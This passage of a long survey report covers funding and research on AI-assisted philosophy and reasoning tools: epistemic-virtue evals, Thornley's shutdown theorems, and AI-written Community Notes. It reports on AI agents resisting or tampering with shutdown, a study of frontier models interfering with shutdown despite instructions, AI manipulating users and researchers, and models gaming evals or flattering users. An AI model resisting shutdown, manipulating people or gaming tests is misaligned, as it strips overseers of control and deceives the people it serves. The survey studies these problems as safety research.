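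It could also be expensive. With five calls to a model per sentence, each using 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), an hour's reading would use 3 million tokens. Forethought's estimate of the price in late 2025 was at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars. Few people would pay that for their own reading, but a newspaper could annotate an article once for all its readers.

In a philosophy paper, the software could check whether an opponent said what the author claims, or notice a key term changing meaning, as Manley did with "deduction". It would have more trouble with unstated assumptions, because every argument has some and philosophers often disagree about which ones need a defense.

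### Epistemic virtue evals

People who use such tools also need to know whether the AI inside them is trustworthy. Forethought proposes a public set of evaluations ("evals") that would score AI models on qualities such as calibration, clarity, and resistance to flattery and bias. Journalists could use the scores to compare the leading systems, and developers would have a target for training.

Flip tests would check a model for bias by giving it pairs of cases that are identical except for one detail, such as which company is accused of breaking a promise. If the model finds its own developer at fault in 40% of cases and a rival in 55%, it favors its developer by 15 percentage points. Changing the user's opinion instead would test for flattery.

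Calibration means that things a model calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Forethought would measure it with proper scoring rules, which give a model its best expected score when it reports the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower is better. If an event really has a 70% chance, these are the expected scores for an honest forecast and for an overconfident forecast of 90%:

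Honest: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

Overconfident: 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

Another test measures "pedantic mode", in which a model tries to say nothing that a careful reader could take as false. The tester extracts every claim such a reader might reasonably attribute to the model and checks each one against sources. A model would lose points for writing "Experts reject this view" if only some experts do.

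Flip tests are especially useful for philosophy because they don't require ground truth. If a model rates an argument about animal suffering as sound when the user is vegetarian and unsound when the user farms pigs, it has made a mistake whichever answer is right. But a model that gives both users the same wrong answer passes, so a model can pass every flip test and still give a mistaken account of consciousness.

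Developers may also train models to score well on the tests without making the models more honest. Forethought suggests varying the tests to make this harder, and says that even imperfect tests of epistemic virtue can be better than none.

### Distrust, misuse and neglect

Even good scores may not reassure people. In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, someone asked whether people would trust the underlying models not to be subtly biased. The reply was that developers would partly find out about biases as they went along and fix problems by changing models or prompts, and that epistemic virtue evals would help. In a further comment, someone objected that even if the models were perfectly fair, half the people such projects need to reach would see them as biased to the left and the other half as biased to the right. The commenter called for a separate model with fully public training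 data.

Evals do little to address this worry about political bias, since people who distrust a model may also distrust whoever tests it. Publishing the training data wouldn't settle the matter either, because nobody can read it all and predict what bias it will produce. Community Notes works better because people with opposing politics have to approve a note before it appears, though this means a true correction may never appear if one side dislikes it.

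Bad actors could use many of these tools too. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help a small clique seize and keep power. Tools that let people make binding commitments could help them extort others with credible threats, or lead humanity to fix important choices before it is wise enough to make them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt see these dangers as reasons to choose carefully what to speed up. In their paper on collective epistemics, they also acknowledge that AI could make public debate much worse, but they leave the risks for a later article.

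Dishonest people can also use tools designed to promote honesty. A propagandist could run a draft through the rhetoric highlighter and rewrite it until the tool highlights nothing. The article might then contain fewer outright falsehoods, which is some improvement, but any remaining manipulation would be the kind the software misses.

The most ordinary risk is that few people will use the tools. Forethought concedes that most people won't seek them out, though the tools are most valuable when they reach many people. It suggests building them into platforms people already use, or selling them to experts who inform everyone else. Weather satellite data, for example, improves forecasts for millions of people, though almost none of them look at it. The first suggestion depends on companies that may earn more from holding people's attention than from informing them. The second seems more promising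 for philosophy, where a few thousand researchers and editors could make good use of a citation checker.

### What has come of the sketches

Forethought's *Strategic awareness tools design sketches* invites people to build the tools and send in ideas. There is no clear case yet of anyone building one because of the series. When a reader of the newsletter asked about concrete projects on scenario planning, the reply pointed to a website called Deep Future, but there is no evidence that the site grew out of the sketches. Forethought also described bots that write notes on X and reliability trackers, but the bots were already running and prototypes of the trackers already existed. The Future of Life Foundation's 2025 fellowship ended two months before the first sketches appeared, so its projects can't have resulted from the series, though the March paper may have influenced them.

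Forethought's *Donate* page credits the group's research with informing AI companies' plans, shaping a career adviser's list of the world's top problems, and helping start a safety-focused venture fund. These are the group's own claims, and none mentions a reasoning tool.

The sketches show that several tools have a plausible design and an affordable price. This is useful to a funder, because a tool without both isn't worth building. But a cost estimate can't show that people who use a rhetoric highlighter end up with more accurate beliefs. To test that, someone would have to give the highlighter to some readers and not others, then compare their judgments.

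### Carlsmith on AIs that do philosophy

The sketches mostly treat AI as an assistant. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, posted in January 2026, Joe Carlsmith argues that advanced AIs will have to do some philosophy themselves. Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy and works on Claude's values at Anthropic, but he was speaking only for himself.

Like Dai, he connects philosophy with how a system behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on. People learn a concept such as honesty from familiar cases and then have to extend it to strange ones. Philosophers revise their judgments about cases and their general principles in light of each other until they fit together. AIs will face many decisions that no human has faced, and they will have to extend human concepts to them.

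Carlsmith doubts that there is always a correct way to extend existing practices. For example, two people could start from the same moral practices, extend them differently, and reach opposite answers about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, without either making a mistake. People may still care that AIs extend the practices in a way they would endorse, so he calls the goal "human-like" philosophy. Teaching it might resemble bringing someone up in a culture more than teaching them physics. He leaves open which humans the AI should resemble.

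He splits the problem into capability and disposition. He thinks sufficiently advanced AIs will probably be capable of human-like philosophy without special effort, though people might want them to have that ability sooner. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to reason that way. A superintelligent AI could know exactly how people would extend their idea of fairness but not be disposed to extend it that way itself.

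Carlsmith's best example is manipulation. An AI adviser might be able to predict your response to any wording. For example, you might agree to a plan if it describes the benefits first but refuse if it starts with the drawbacks. It can't just ask you which description is fair, because the way it explains the problem may determine your answer. In other cases, the situation may be too complicated for a human to understand, or there may not be time to ask. Carlsmith thinks that systematic manipulation of people by AIs could be a permanent catastrophe, and that philosophers still have a poor understanding of where manipulation begins.

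He also argues against overstating the importance of philosophy. An AI doesn't need a subtle theory to know that people object to its killing them or lying about its motives. People often get ethical questions wrong and can usually recover. So he would first build AIs that follow instructions and don't turn on people, then use them to help with the harder philosophical questions. Questions about manipulation may need answers before then, because the AIs that help with that research could already be manipulating the researchers.

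This gives funders a narrower and more urgent target than "automate philosophy". Carlsmith suggests collecting examples of people reasoning well about real situations, which he expects to be more useful than typical academic papers, and studying how AIs change their principles when given a chance to reflect. One modest project of this kind would collect borderline cases of manipulation and have careful people explain where they draw the line and why. It would need to record disagreements, since Carlsmith expects different people to endorse different ways of reasoning.

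### Grading philosophy that is better than ours

Carlsmith thinks ethics may be harder to evaluate than other speculative subjects. Researchers can test a forecaster on old or short-term forecasts, but no event ever confirms a moral theory. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog discusses two ways around this problem. He thinks there is maybe a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

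The "escalating ladder" relies on people often being able to recognize better philosophy than they can write. Philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions, and developers would use the grades to produce AIs slightly better than the philosophers. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. As with Leong's wisdom explosion, a small bias in the philosophers' grading could grow at every step. The post suggests running several ladders and trusting the answers they converge on, but AIs that learned from the same books could agree because they make the same mistakes.

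The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. For example, one might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might favor simple theories. The AIs would compete on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and people would then ask the winner about philosophy.

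The contest at least uses ground truth where it exists. But an AI that prefers simple theories could do best in physics even if morality isn't simple. The post admits that the right method may differ between subjects, and that an AI may need the right moral intuitions to begin with. If Carlsmith is right that some good philosophy is specific to humans, the contest could also pick an AI that reasons brilliantly but extends our values in a way we would reject. Researchers could try a small version now by checking whether the models that forecast best also do best when philosophers grade their work blind.

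### The end of the Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, one of the main university centres for work on such questions, closed at the end of July 2025. It opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good, and employed philosophers, economists and psychologists. Saad, Thornley and William MacAskill, who is now at Forethought, all worked there. The institute's *History of GPI* records the closing date but gives no reason.

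Lack of past support doesn't fully explain the closure, since Open Philanthropy had recommended two grants totaling £2,395,000 for the institute's operating costs, on top of support in February 2023. The institute held 20 academic workshops, and its researchers published widely in philosophy journals, including Thornley's paper on the shutdown problem. Its publication list has sections on risks from AI and on digital minds, but none on automating philosophy. The field mainly lost a place where philosophers could work on unusual questions about the future and still build an academic career.

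Forethought offers some philosophers jobs outside academia. It has a small staff and shares its findings mainly with think tanks, AI companies and policymakers. Ideas may reach the people who could use them sooner this way than through a journal, but the work does less to help a young philosopher get a university post. Philosophers who want to stay in academia and still work on these questions now depend more on fellowships.

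## Fellowships and grants that pay philosophers to work on AI

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 fellowship is the best-documented program that has paid philosophers to work on AI. It shows what a funder gets by paying trained philosophers to work on a new subject. The fellowship didn't aim to automate philosophy, but two of the fellows later turned to philosophy written by machines.

### The 2023 cohort

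An organizer, commenting on the 2022 announcement by Edson and colleagues, said the center mainly wanted people at doctoral level or above but would consider an undergraduate with a lot of research experience. The center also took professors, according to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, a collection of drafts that the fellows posted for feedback. Fellows worked full-time and could continue their earlier research during those hours only if it fitted the program. Guest speakers included the ethicists Shelly Kagan and Peter Railton and two DeepMind researchers, Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah.

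The Center for AI Safety wanted fellows to find an unclear concept in writing about AI safety, clarify it using philosophical methods, and publish the result for researchers and decision-makers to use. A commenter on the announcement, evidently Wei Dai, wanted the fellows to go further and listed topics he hoped they would study, with metaphilosophy first. An organizer promised to look at his suggestions, but nothing on the fellowship's news list is about metaphilosophy.

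The organizers hoped to repeat the program the following year if the first round went well. They apparently never did, since the center's page still describes only the 2023 cohort. The page includes no explanation. By spring 2025, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was recruiting part-time researchers through another organization's fellowship, but he wanted people with machine-learning experience.

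### What became of the papers

The center didn't list all of its eighteen papers, but at least five of the nine drafts on its news page reached a journal:

| Draft from 2023 | Later history |
|---|---|
| Thornley, "There are No Coherence Theorems" | No journal version traced |
| Goldstein, "Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI" | No journal version traced |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, "The Polarity Problem" | No journal version traced |
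| D'Alessandro, "Is Deontological AI Safe?" | *Philosophical Studies*, as "Deontology and safe artificial intelligence" |
| Goldstein, "Shutdown-Seeking AI" | *Philosophical Studies*, same title |
| Gallow, "Instrumental Convergence?" | *Philosophical Studies*, apparently as "Instrumental divergence" |
| Barrington, "Absolutist AI" | No journal version traced |
| Park, Goldstein and others, "AI Deception" | *Patterns*, 2024 |
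| Thornley, "The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems" | *Philosophical Studies*, with a new subtitle |

The other four may have become parts of later papers, so a missing journal version doesn't mean that anyone abandoned the idea.

The *Philosophical Studies* papers appeared in volume 182, issue 7, which seems to be the special issue on AI safety that Hendrycks and one of the fellows, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, edited. The Dutch national library's catalogue, the Digitale Bibliotheek, lists 22 articles in the issue. At least seven have a first author from the fellowship. The rest include work by Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind and by academic philosophers such as David Thorstad and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Subjects range from lie detectors for language models to the welfare of AI systems, but judging by the titles, no article is about automating philosophy.

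The issue is good evidence that philosophers outside the program wanted to write about AI safety and could publish on it in a respected journal. It is weaker evidence of the fellows' quality, because one of the fellows and the head of the sponsoring organization chose what went into it.

Some of the fellows' articles try to define the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that people should judge any effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary lines between kinds of harm. Others test proposals for making AI safe. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024), William D'Alessandro asks whether following deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules and duties, would make AI safe. He concludes that an AI could follow standard versions of these rules and still not be especially safe.

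The total is at least twelve journal articles, counting the four papers that the news page already listed as published and three more by fellows in the special issue. Some of these may not be among the center's eighteen, which is one reason $80,000 a paper is only a rough figure. Another is that Open Philanthropy didn't say how much of its $1,433,000 went to the fellowship and how much to the workshop and competition prizes.

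The estimated cost per paper depends heavily on the assumptions. The news page names ten philosophers who seem to have been fellows. If each received $60,000, their stipends totaled $600,000, or about $33,000 for each of the eighteen papers, excluding housing and student fees. Dividing the whole grant by the twelve traceable articles gives about $119,000 per article. Neither figure includes what universities paid the fellows before and after the program, when they did some of the work. Some papers would have been written anyway, so each additional paper could have cost much more than these averages.

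### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) looks for a way to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Competence matters because developers who can't have an agent that is both safe and useful may choose a useful but unsafe one.

An agent can have a reason to resist shutdown even if it has no special attachment to existing. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thornley tries to show exactly which features of an agent lead it to resist shutdown. He uses words such as "prefer" for agents that act as if they have preferences.

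Suppose an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. The chance of a press is, say, 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. Thornley's First Theorem applies to agents that meet six conditions:

| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Which of two prospects the agent prefers doesn't depend on what else is available. |
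| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would do next after each possible action, and uses this to evaluate the action. |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to tamper with the button. |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't care how probability is split between them. |
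| Transitivity | If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y. |

If such an agent prefers what happens when the button is not pressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press, because that raises the chance of its preferred outcome from 50% to 90%. If it prefers what happens after a press, it will try to cause one. It leaves people in control of the button only if it has no preference either way.

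The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will seldom be in that position. The theorem adds a condition called Completeness, under which an agent with no preference between two prospects is exactly indifferent between them, so any small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It might shut down early or late, having discovered from zero to five facts. For either length of life, it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with three. It prefers a long life with four facts to a long life with three, so it must also prefer a long life with four to a short life with three. The agent can therefore be indifferent between any given short life and at most one long life. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, so it must have a preference in at least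 30 of them. In many of these cases, it would have a reason to tamper with the shutdown button.

The First Theorem assumes that the agent gives up nothing by manipulating the shutdown button. In reality, manipulating it takes time and effort, which might deter the agent. The Third Theorem addresses this by considering agents that sometimes give up something now to get more later. Suppose an agent prefers discovering four facts today and seven tomorrow to discovering five today and four tomorrow. It also prefers five today and four tomorrow to five today followed by shutdown. By transitivity, it prefers four today and seven tomorrow to five today followed by shutdown, so it will accept discovering one fewer fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. Thornley concludes that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

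In this example, the agent that stays on also gains three extra facts tomorrow, so the comparison doesn't show that it would give up a fact today just to stay on. The theorem shows that some trades of this kind exist, but not how often an agent would face one.

Thornley's theorems don't rule out safe shutdown, but they imply that an agent will reliably leave the button alone only if it violates at least one of their conditions. One obvious candidate is indifference to tampering, since developers could train agents to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts that this is reliable, because tampering is a complicated idea and nobody can check that an agent has learned to avoid every form of it strongly enough. An agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead, so it would be useless. He decided to work on agents that violate Completeness.

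### From the theorems to trained agents

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. In his ice cream analogy, you might have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, but still prefer mint chocolate chip to plain mint. This violates Completeness, which requires anyone with no preference between pistachio and mint to prefer an improved mint to pistachio.

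Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips if it shuts down early and 50 if it shuts down late. Guarding the button costs one paperclip in either case but raises the chance of a late shutdown from 50% to 90%. An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips would compare these:

Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30

Guard the button: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 49 = 45

An agent that weighed the change in its odds of being shut down would guard the button. Thornley's agent ignores that change and compares only lives of the same length. Guarding the button gives it 9 paperclips instead of 10 in a short life, and 49 instead of 50 in a long one, so it leaves the button alone. This works even though people don't want it to make paperclips, so Thornley sees the proposal as a backup in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals.

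To produce such agents, he would reward them less for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and stop them from observing or remembering their earlier choices. An agent that can't remember its last choice can't deliberately alternate between lengths, so its best policy is to choose at random.

Some philosophers think incomplete preferences are irrational because others can exploit an agent that has them. Someone could offer a series of trades that leaves the agent paying for what it could have had for free. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Critics may call that irrational too, but an engineer only needs to know that the agent can do it.

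Thornley and four coauthors reported that the training method worked well on simple agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes further tests by Cullen and colleagues, who trained neural-network agents to collect coins on a grid. The agents could lengthen the game by moving onto certain squares. The researchers scored them partly on how evenly they chose between long and short games, and concluded that the training might be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown.

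The researchers also scored the agents' usefulness, but only against the best possible performance in a game of the same length. An agent that ends half its games early can therefore get a perfect score, even though its owner might have wanted the extra coins. The length of a game is also obvious on a grid, but an agent that works across several computers and starts other programs may have no clear moment of shutdown, so it is hard to know whether the training would carry over.

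Other researchers have taken up the problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a human who sends an AI both preferences and shutdown instructions, and likewise argues for incomplete preferences. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a test of whether AI agents accept shutdown, cites three of Thornley's papers. These citations are better evidence of uptake than publication alone, though they don't show that the test depends on his theorems.

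### The case for language agents

Simon Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2023. A language agent, as they use the term, is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text. Their argument goes roughly like this:

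1. The harder it is to align powerful AI systems, the more likely people are to lose control of one, with catastrophic results.
2. Alignment is hard partly because developers reward the wrong behavior, partly because systems learn the wrong goal even from good rewards, and partly because people can't read a system's reasoning.
3. Language agents reduce all three problems. A developer can state the goal in English, the language model already understands what the words mean, and people can read the agent's plans.
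4. So if developers build language agents instead of agents trained from scratch with rewards, the risk of catastrophe falls.

A robot rewarded whenever its camera sees no dirt might learn to cover the camera. A language agent could instead be told to "clean the kitchen", and if it planned to cover the camera, someone could read the plan and stop it.

The argument relies most on the third step, which requires that the written goals and plans really control what the agent does, and that the language model has no aims of its own that interfere. Goldstein also worried in an online comment that systems with such a clear structure might not work that well, in which case developers might not use them, however safe they are.

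Inchul Yum objected that easier alignment would also make it easier for malicious people to get an AI to do what they want. Kirk-Giannini replied in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, which PhilArchive lists under 2024. Yum's objection challenges the inference that language agents make the world safer because they are easier to control, not the claim that they are easier to control. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were concerned with humans losing control of AI, so a full estimate of the danger would also have to include misuse.

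Their prediction about technology has held up well. By 2025, as Thornley notes, AI agents built around language models could click, type and search on a computer much as a person does. But developers now also use rewards to train the models themselves to reason and carry out tasks. This can bring back the first two problems, because a model may learn aims in training that are not in its written instructions.

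In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish report that some leading models interfere with a shutdown mechanism so they can finish a task, even when their instructions forbid this. Giving an agent a clear goal in English therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that their claim was comparative, and that an equally capable agent without readable plans might be worse. Nobody has built such an agent, so their main claim remains hard to test.

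### From philosophy about AI to philosophy by AI

Philosophers paid by the fellowship produced publishable ideas about AI, including one by Thornley that machine-learning researchers could test. The fellowship's record can't show whether an AI could have found these ideas, or whether more money would help researchers build one that could.

Thornley's work suggests which parts of philosophy might be easier to automate. A computer can check a proof, and an experiment can test whether a training method produces the intended behavior. It is much harder to check the decision to focus on Completeness, or the judgment that a condition is realistic for useful agents. An AI that proved new theorems about shutdown would contribute to the field, but someone would still have to decide which theorems matter.

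The two subjects also overlap. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's survey of AI safety research that philosophers can contribute to, includes scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems much more capable than their designers. Anyone who relied on an AI's philosophical conclusions would face the same problem, so progress on oversight could help with automated philosophy even if the researchers had a different aim.

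The clearest connection is Goldstein's article with Claude and Thornley's competition for AI-written philosophy. The fellowship may have led to both men's interest, but they may also have become interested because AI got much better at writing philosophy in the three years after it.

The center hasn't published a list of where its fellows work now, and the available records cover only a few of them. Goldstein was at the University of Hong Kong in December 2025, when Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered critics of their work on whether humanity would survive very powerful AI (*AI Survival Stories*, 2025). Thornley was still at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in spring 2025, a few months before it closed.

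Kirk-Giannini's career shows why it is hard to credit the fellowship for its fellows' work on AI. According to Rutgers University, he had already turned part of his research toward AI and other new technologies as a graduate student, before he joined Rutgers University–Newark in 2019. The fellowship gave him time and colleagues, and probably led to the special issue.

### Smaller and later schemes

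The Future Impact Group (FIG) fellowship offers much less time. Its spring 2025 fellows would work 5 to 10 hours a week, or 60 to 120 hours over a typical twelve-week project, compared with about 1,200 hours in seven months of full-time work. FIG presents the program as a way to gain experience and doesn't mention a stipend. Fellows join an established researcher's project, so they don't need to find a good question. The expected results are modest. Thornley's fellows would aim first for a blog post, and Patrick Butlin, who studies whether AI systems could matter morally, wanted literature summaries of 8 to 15 pages.

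Thornley offered several topics that follow from his theorems. One was whether developers could control agents by making them impatient, which would violate a condition of the Third Theorem. Most of the other projects were also philosophy about AI, on subjects such as consciousness, threats and inequality, but one aimed to train AI to reason about decision theory. Students in a part-time program like this are probably more likely to learn whether they like the work than to produce a major result.

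Columbia University's ValuesLab gives students $2,500 for a semester of independent research, along with a mentor and computing resources if they need them. A stipend from the Center for AI Safety is about 24 times as large. All three winners for 2025/26 were undergraduates. Owen Kichizo Terry planned an index of how far AI systems will cooperate with attempts to change their values, which is related to Thornley's concern but broader. Arav Dhoot wanted to edit a fact inside a language model so that related beliefs change with it, and to compare this with how people revise their beliefs. Bonnie Yang planned to study how AI agents in video games develop shared customs. All three projects involve building or measuring something, so a student can learn from them even if they produce no new philosophy.

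Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that funds research, spends far more on AI in the humanities, but little of it on philosophy. In December 2025, it announced $11 million for up to 23 teams, or about $480,000 per team if all 23 are funded (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). Most study history, literature, art or damaged texts. An Oxford team will try to read carbonized papyrus scrolls without unrolling them, hoping to learn more about the Epicureans and ancient ideas about free will. A Hong Kong team is building a research assistant to search digital archives for material on Neo-Confucian thought. These projects could give philosophers new texts to interpret, but none is designed to have AI produce or evaluate philosophical arguments.

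A separate Schmidt program, AI2050, supports individual researchers. Daily Nous reports that it awarded the philosopher David Danks a three-year fellowship worth $1 million. That is about 70% of the grant that funded the Center for AI Safety's whole cohort and other expenses. Such an award lets an established philosopher hire people and plan several years ahead, but it makes the result depend heavily on one person's choice of topic.

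OpenAI's $1 million grant to Duke University comes closer to automating part of ethics. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who was also a guest speaker at the 2023 fellowship, leads the project with Jana Schaich Borg. According to eWeek's *OpenAI funding AI morality research*, they are exploring algorithms that can predict people's moral judgments. Researchers can check such predictions by asking people what they think. If 70% of people say a kidney should go to the younger of two patients, a system that predicts 70% is accurate, even if those people are wrong about who should get the kidney.

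Such a system could still be useful for warning a hospital that most patients would find a policy unfair, or for showing that people's judgments change with the wording of a question. But it would need another method to find out when the majority is mistaken, and finding that out is a large part of what moral philosophers do.

Little about the project is public. heise online's *Predicting moral decisions* relays a report that Sinnott-Armstrong said he wasn't allowed to talk about the work. The article says the funding would end in 2025, while Duke University's *Making Moral AI* gives an end date of 30 June 2026. Some of the thinking has reached the public through Schaich Borg's slides, *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, which credit OpenAI among her funders.

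OpenAI and Duke have a separate partnership that funds tools to help researchers. *Duke funds four AI metascience projects through OpenAI partnership* describes one called Consilience, a voice-based assistant for conversations between people from different disciplines. It would translate technical terms, prompt people to reflect, and point out connections between fields. The team, which includes Sinnott-Armstrong, planned to try it with groups of graduate students at a university hackathon.

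## Fellowships and grants that pay people to build reasoning tools

The Future of Life Foundation's 2025 fellowship paid people to build tools that help others think. Two projects the foundation funded have detailed public records: a bot that writes fact-checks for the social network X, and an experiment on how chatbots change people's political opinions. Both needed a way to judge answers that people disagree about, though neither does philosophy. The bot depends on approval from people who usually disagree with one another, and the experiment uses the opinions people reach after careful discussion.

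### Twelve weeks to build a prototype

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) ran its *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship* from 14 July to 3 October 2025. The job listing describes a full-time contract open to people anywhere in the world, including those early in their careers. FLF offered fellows $25,000 to $50,000, guidance from experts, and space in a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. It said it might keep supporting some projects afterward or help fellows start new organizations.

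The stipend is about $2,100 to $4,200 a week. The Center for AI Safety paid its philosophers about $2,000 a week for seven months, plus housing and student fees. Twelve weeks is a reasonable time to build a prototype and show it to users, but it is short for a philosophy paper, because peer review alone can take longer.

The foundation asked for tools that help people understand complicated situations and coordinate. It didn't ask for philosophy, so a shortage of philosophy among the results doesn't mean anyone tried it and failed.

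### How a Community Note wins approval

Volunteers write Community Notes with sources and rate one another's drafts. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They run the program at SpaceXAI, so they know it well but are also assessing their own product.

A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The software looks for numbers that best explain all the ratings together. In simplified form, it predicts each rating like this:

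Rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that these viewpoints still line up closely with the political left and right.

Suppose left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters have a viewpoint of +1, and ignore the first two terms. Ten people rate note A. All eight on the right find it helpful, and both on the left don't. Ten people also rate note B, five from each side, and four from each side find it helpful. Both notes have 80% approval, but the software scores them differently:

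Note A: helpfulness + slant = 1, and helpfulness − slant = 0, so helpfulness = 0.5

Note B: helpfulness + slant = 0.8, and helpfulness − slant = 0.8, so helpfulness = 0.8

Note A gets less credit because its slant explains much of its support. Real scores are lower than these because the software pulls them toward zero, most strongly for notes with few ratings. A note generally needs at least ten ratings before X will show it and at least five before X will label it unhelpful.

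Approval from both sides doesn't prove that a note is true, because both sides can share a mistake. Still, human-written notes have done well on accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were rated entirely accurate, and another in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared. The second study measured an effect on sharing, but it doesn't show whether notes make anyone reason better.

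### The first AI-written note

X admitted its first AI writer on 2 September 2025, while the fellowship was running. Nathan Young, writing as nathanpmyoung in *World's First AI Community Note*, announced soon afterward that his team's bot had written the first AI note to win approval. The bot worked in five steps:

1. X sent it some of the posts for which enough users had requested a note.
2. Perplexity Sonar Pro, a model that searches the web, found relevant articles and summarized them with citations.
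3. Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the post needed a correction and, if so, drafted one.
4. The bot opened the link in the draft and checked that the page supported the note, because language models often make up links.
5. Claude applied three filters. They removed notes on posts that were sarcastic or rhetorical, notes that said something hadn't happened, and notes that mostly agreed with the post.

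The filter against saying that something hadn't happened was a response to the bot's persistent habit of denying events after seeing only a handful of search results. When people on X speculated that Donald Trump had died, one bad draft called the rumors false. Young preferred a version that said only that, according to Reuters, people had seen Trump golfing on 29 August. That note claimed no more than its source could support and let readers draw their own conclusion. Forethought's proposed test of "pedantic mode" would also reward keeping claims within the evidence.

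Young reported several more approved notes and over 700,000 views in three weeks, though he called the bot mediocre. He didn't say how many notes it had submitted, so its success rate can't be compared with other writers'. The views show that the notes reached people outside the program, which few projects in this field have done, but they don't show what those people thought of the notes.

He also thanked the investor Jaan Tallinn and, separately, the Future of Life Foundation, and doubted that his team would have done the work without their funding. A grateful recipient has some reason to say this, but most programs have less direct evidence that their funding made a difference.

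### Whether AI notes are better than human ones

The best test of AI notes comes from Li and Bakker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who ran their own bot on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| X's algorithm judged the note helpful | 13.07% | 18.02% |
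| X's algorithm judged the note unhelpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average helpfulness score, using only people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

About 211 of the AI notes won approval. The bot did worse than people in the first row, but it started at a disadvantage. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas humans could write as soon as they saw a problem. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI notes. Later notes get fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalizes.

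To deal with this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, which gave the AI notes the small advantage in the last row. They also modeled 108,169 individual ratings. Among people in the political center, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1.

They conclude that the AI notes did better among raters with different political views, which is true of the simple averages. Their model gives a less even picture. If v is the rater's viewpoint, with positive numbers on the right, the model's estimate of the AI advantage is:

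0.104 − 0.087v − 0.190v²

For a rater at −0.5, the advantage is 0.10, almost the same as in the center. At +0.5 it is about 0.01, and it disappears at about +0.55. In a version that sorts raters into three groups, right-leaning raters favor the AI notes by only about 0.01. Right-leaning raters don't seem to dislike the AI notes, but most of the advantage comes from other raters.

The bot had its clearest advantage on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker think it does best where authoritative sources have already established the facts. Its results are therefore a poor guide to how a similar tool would handle a dispute about consciousness, where the authorities disagree.

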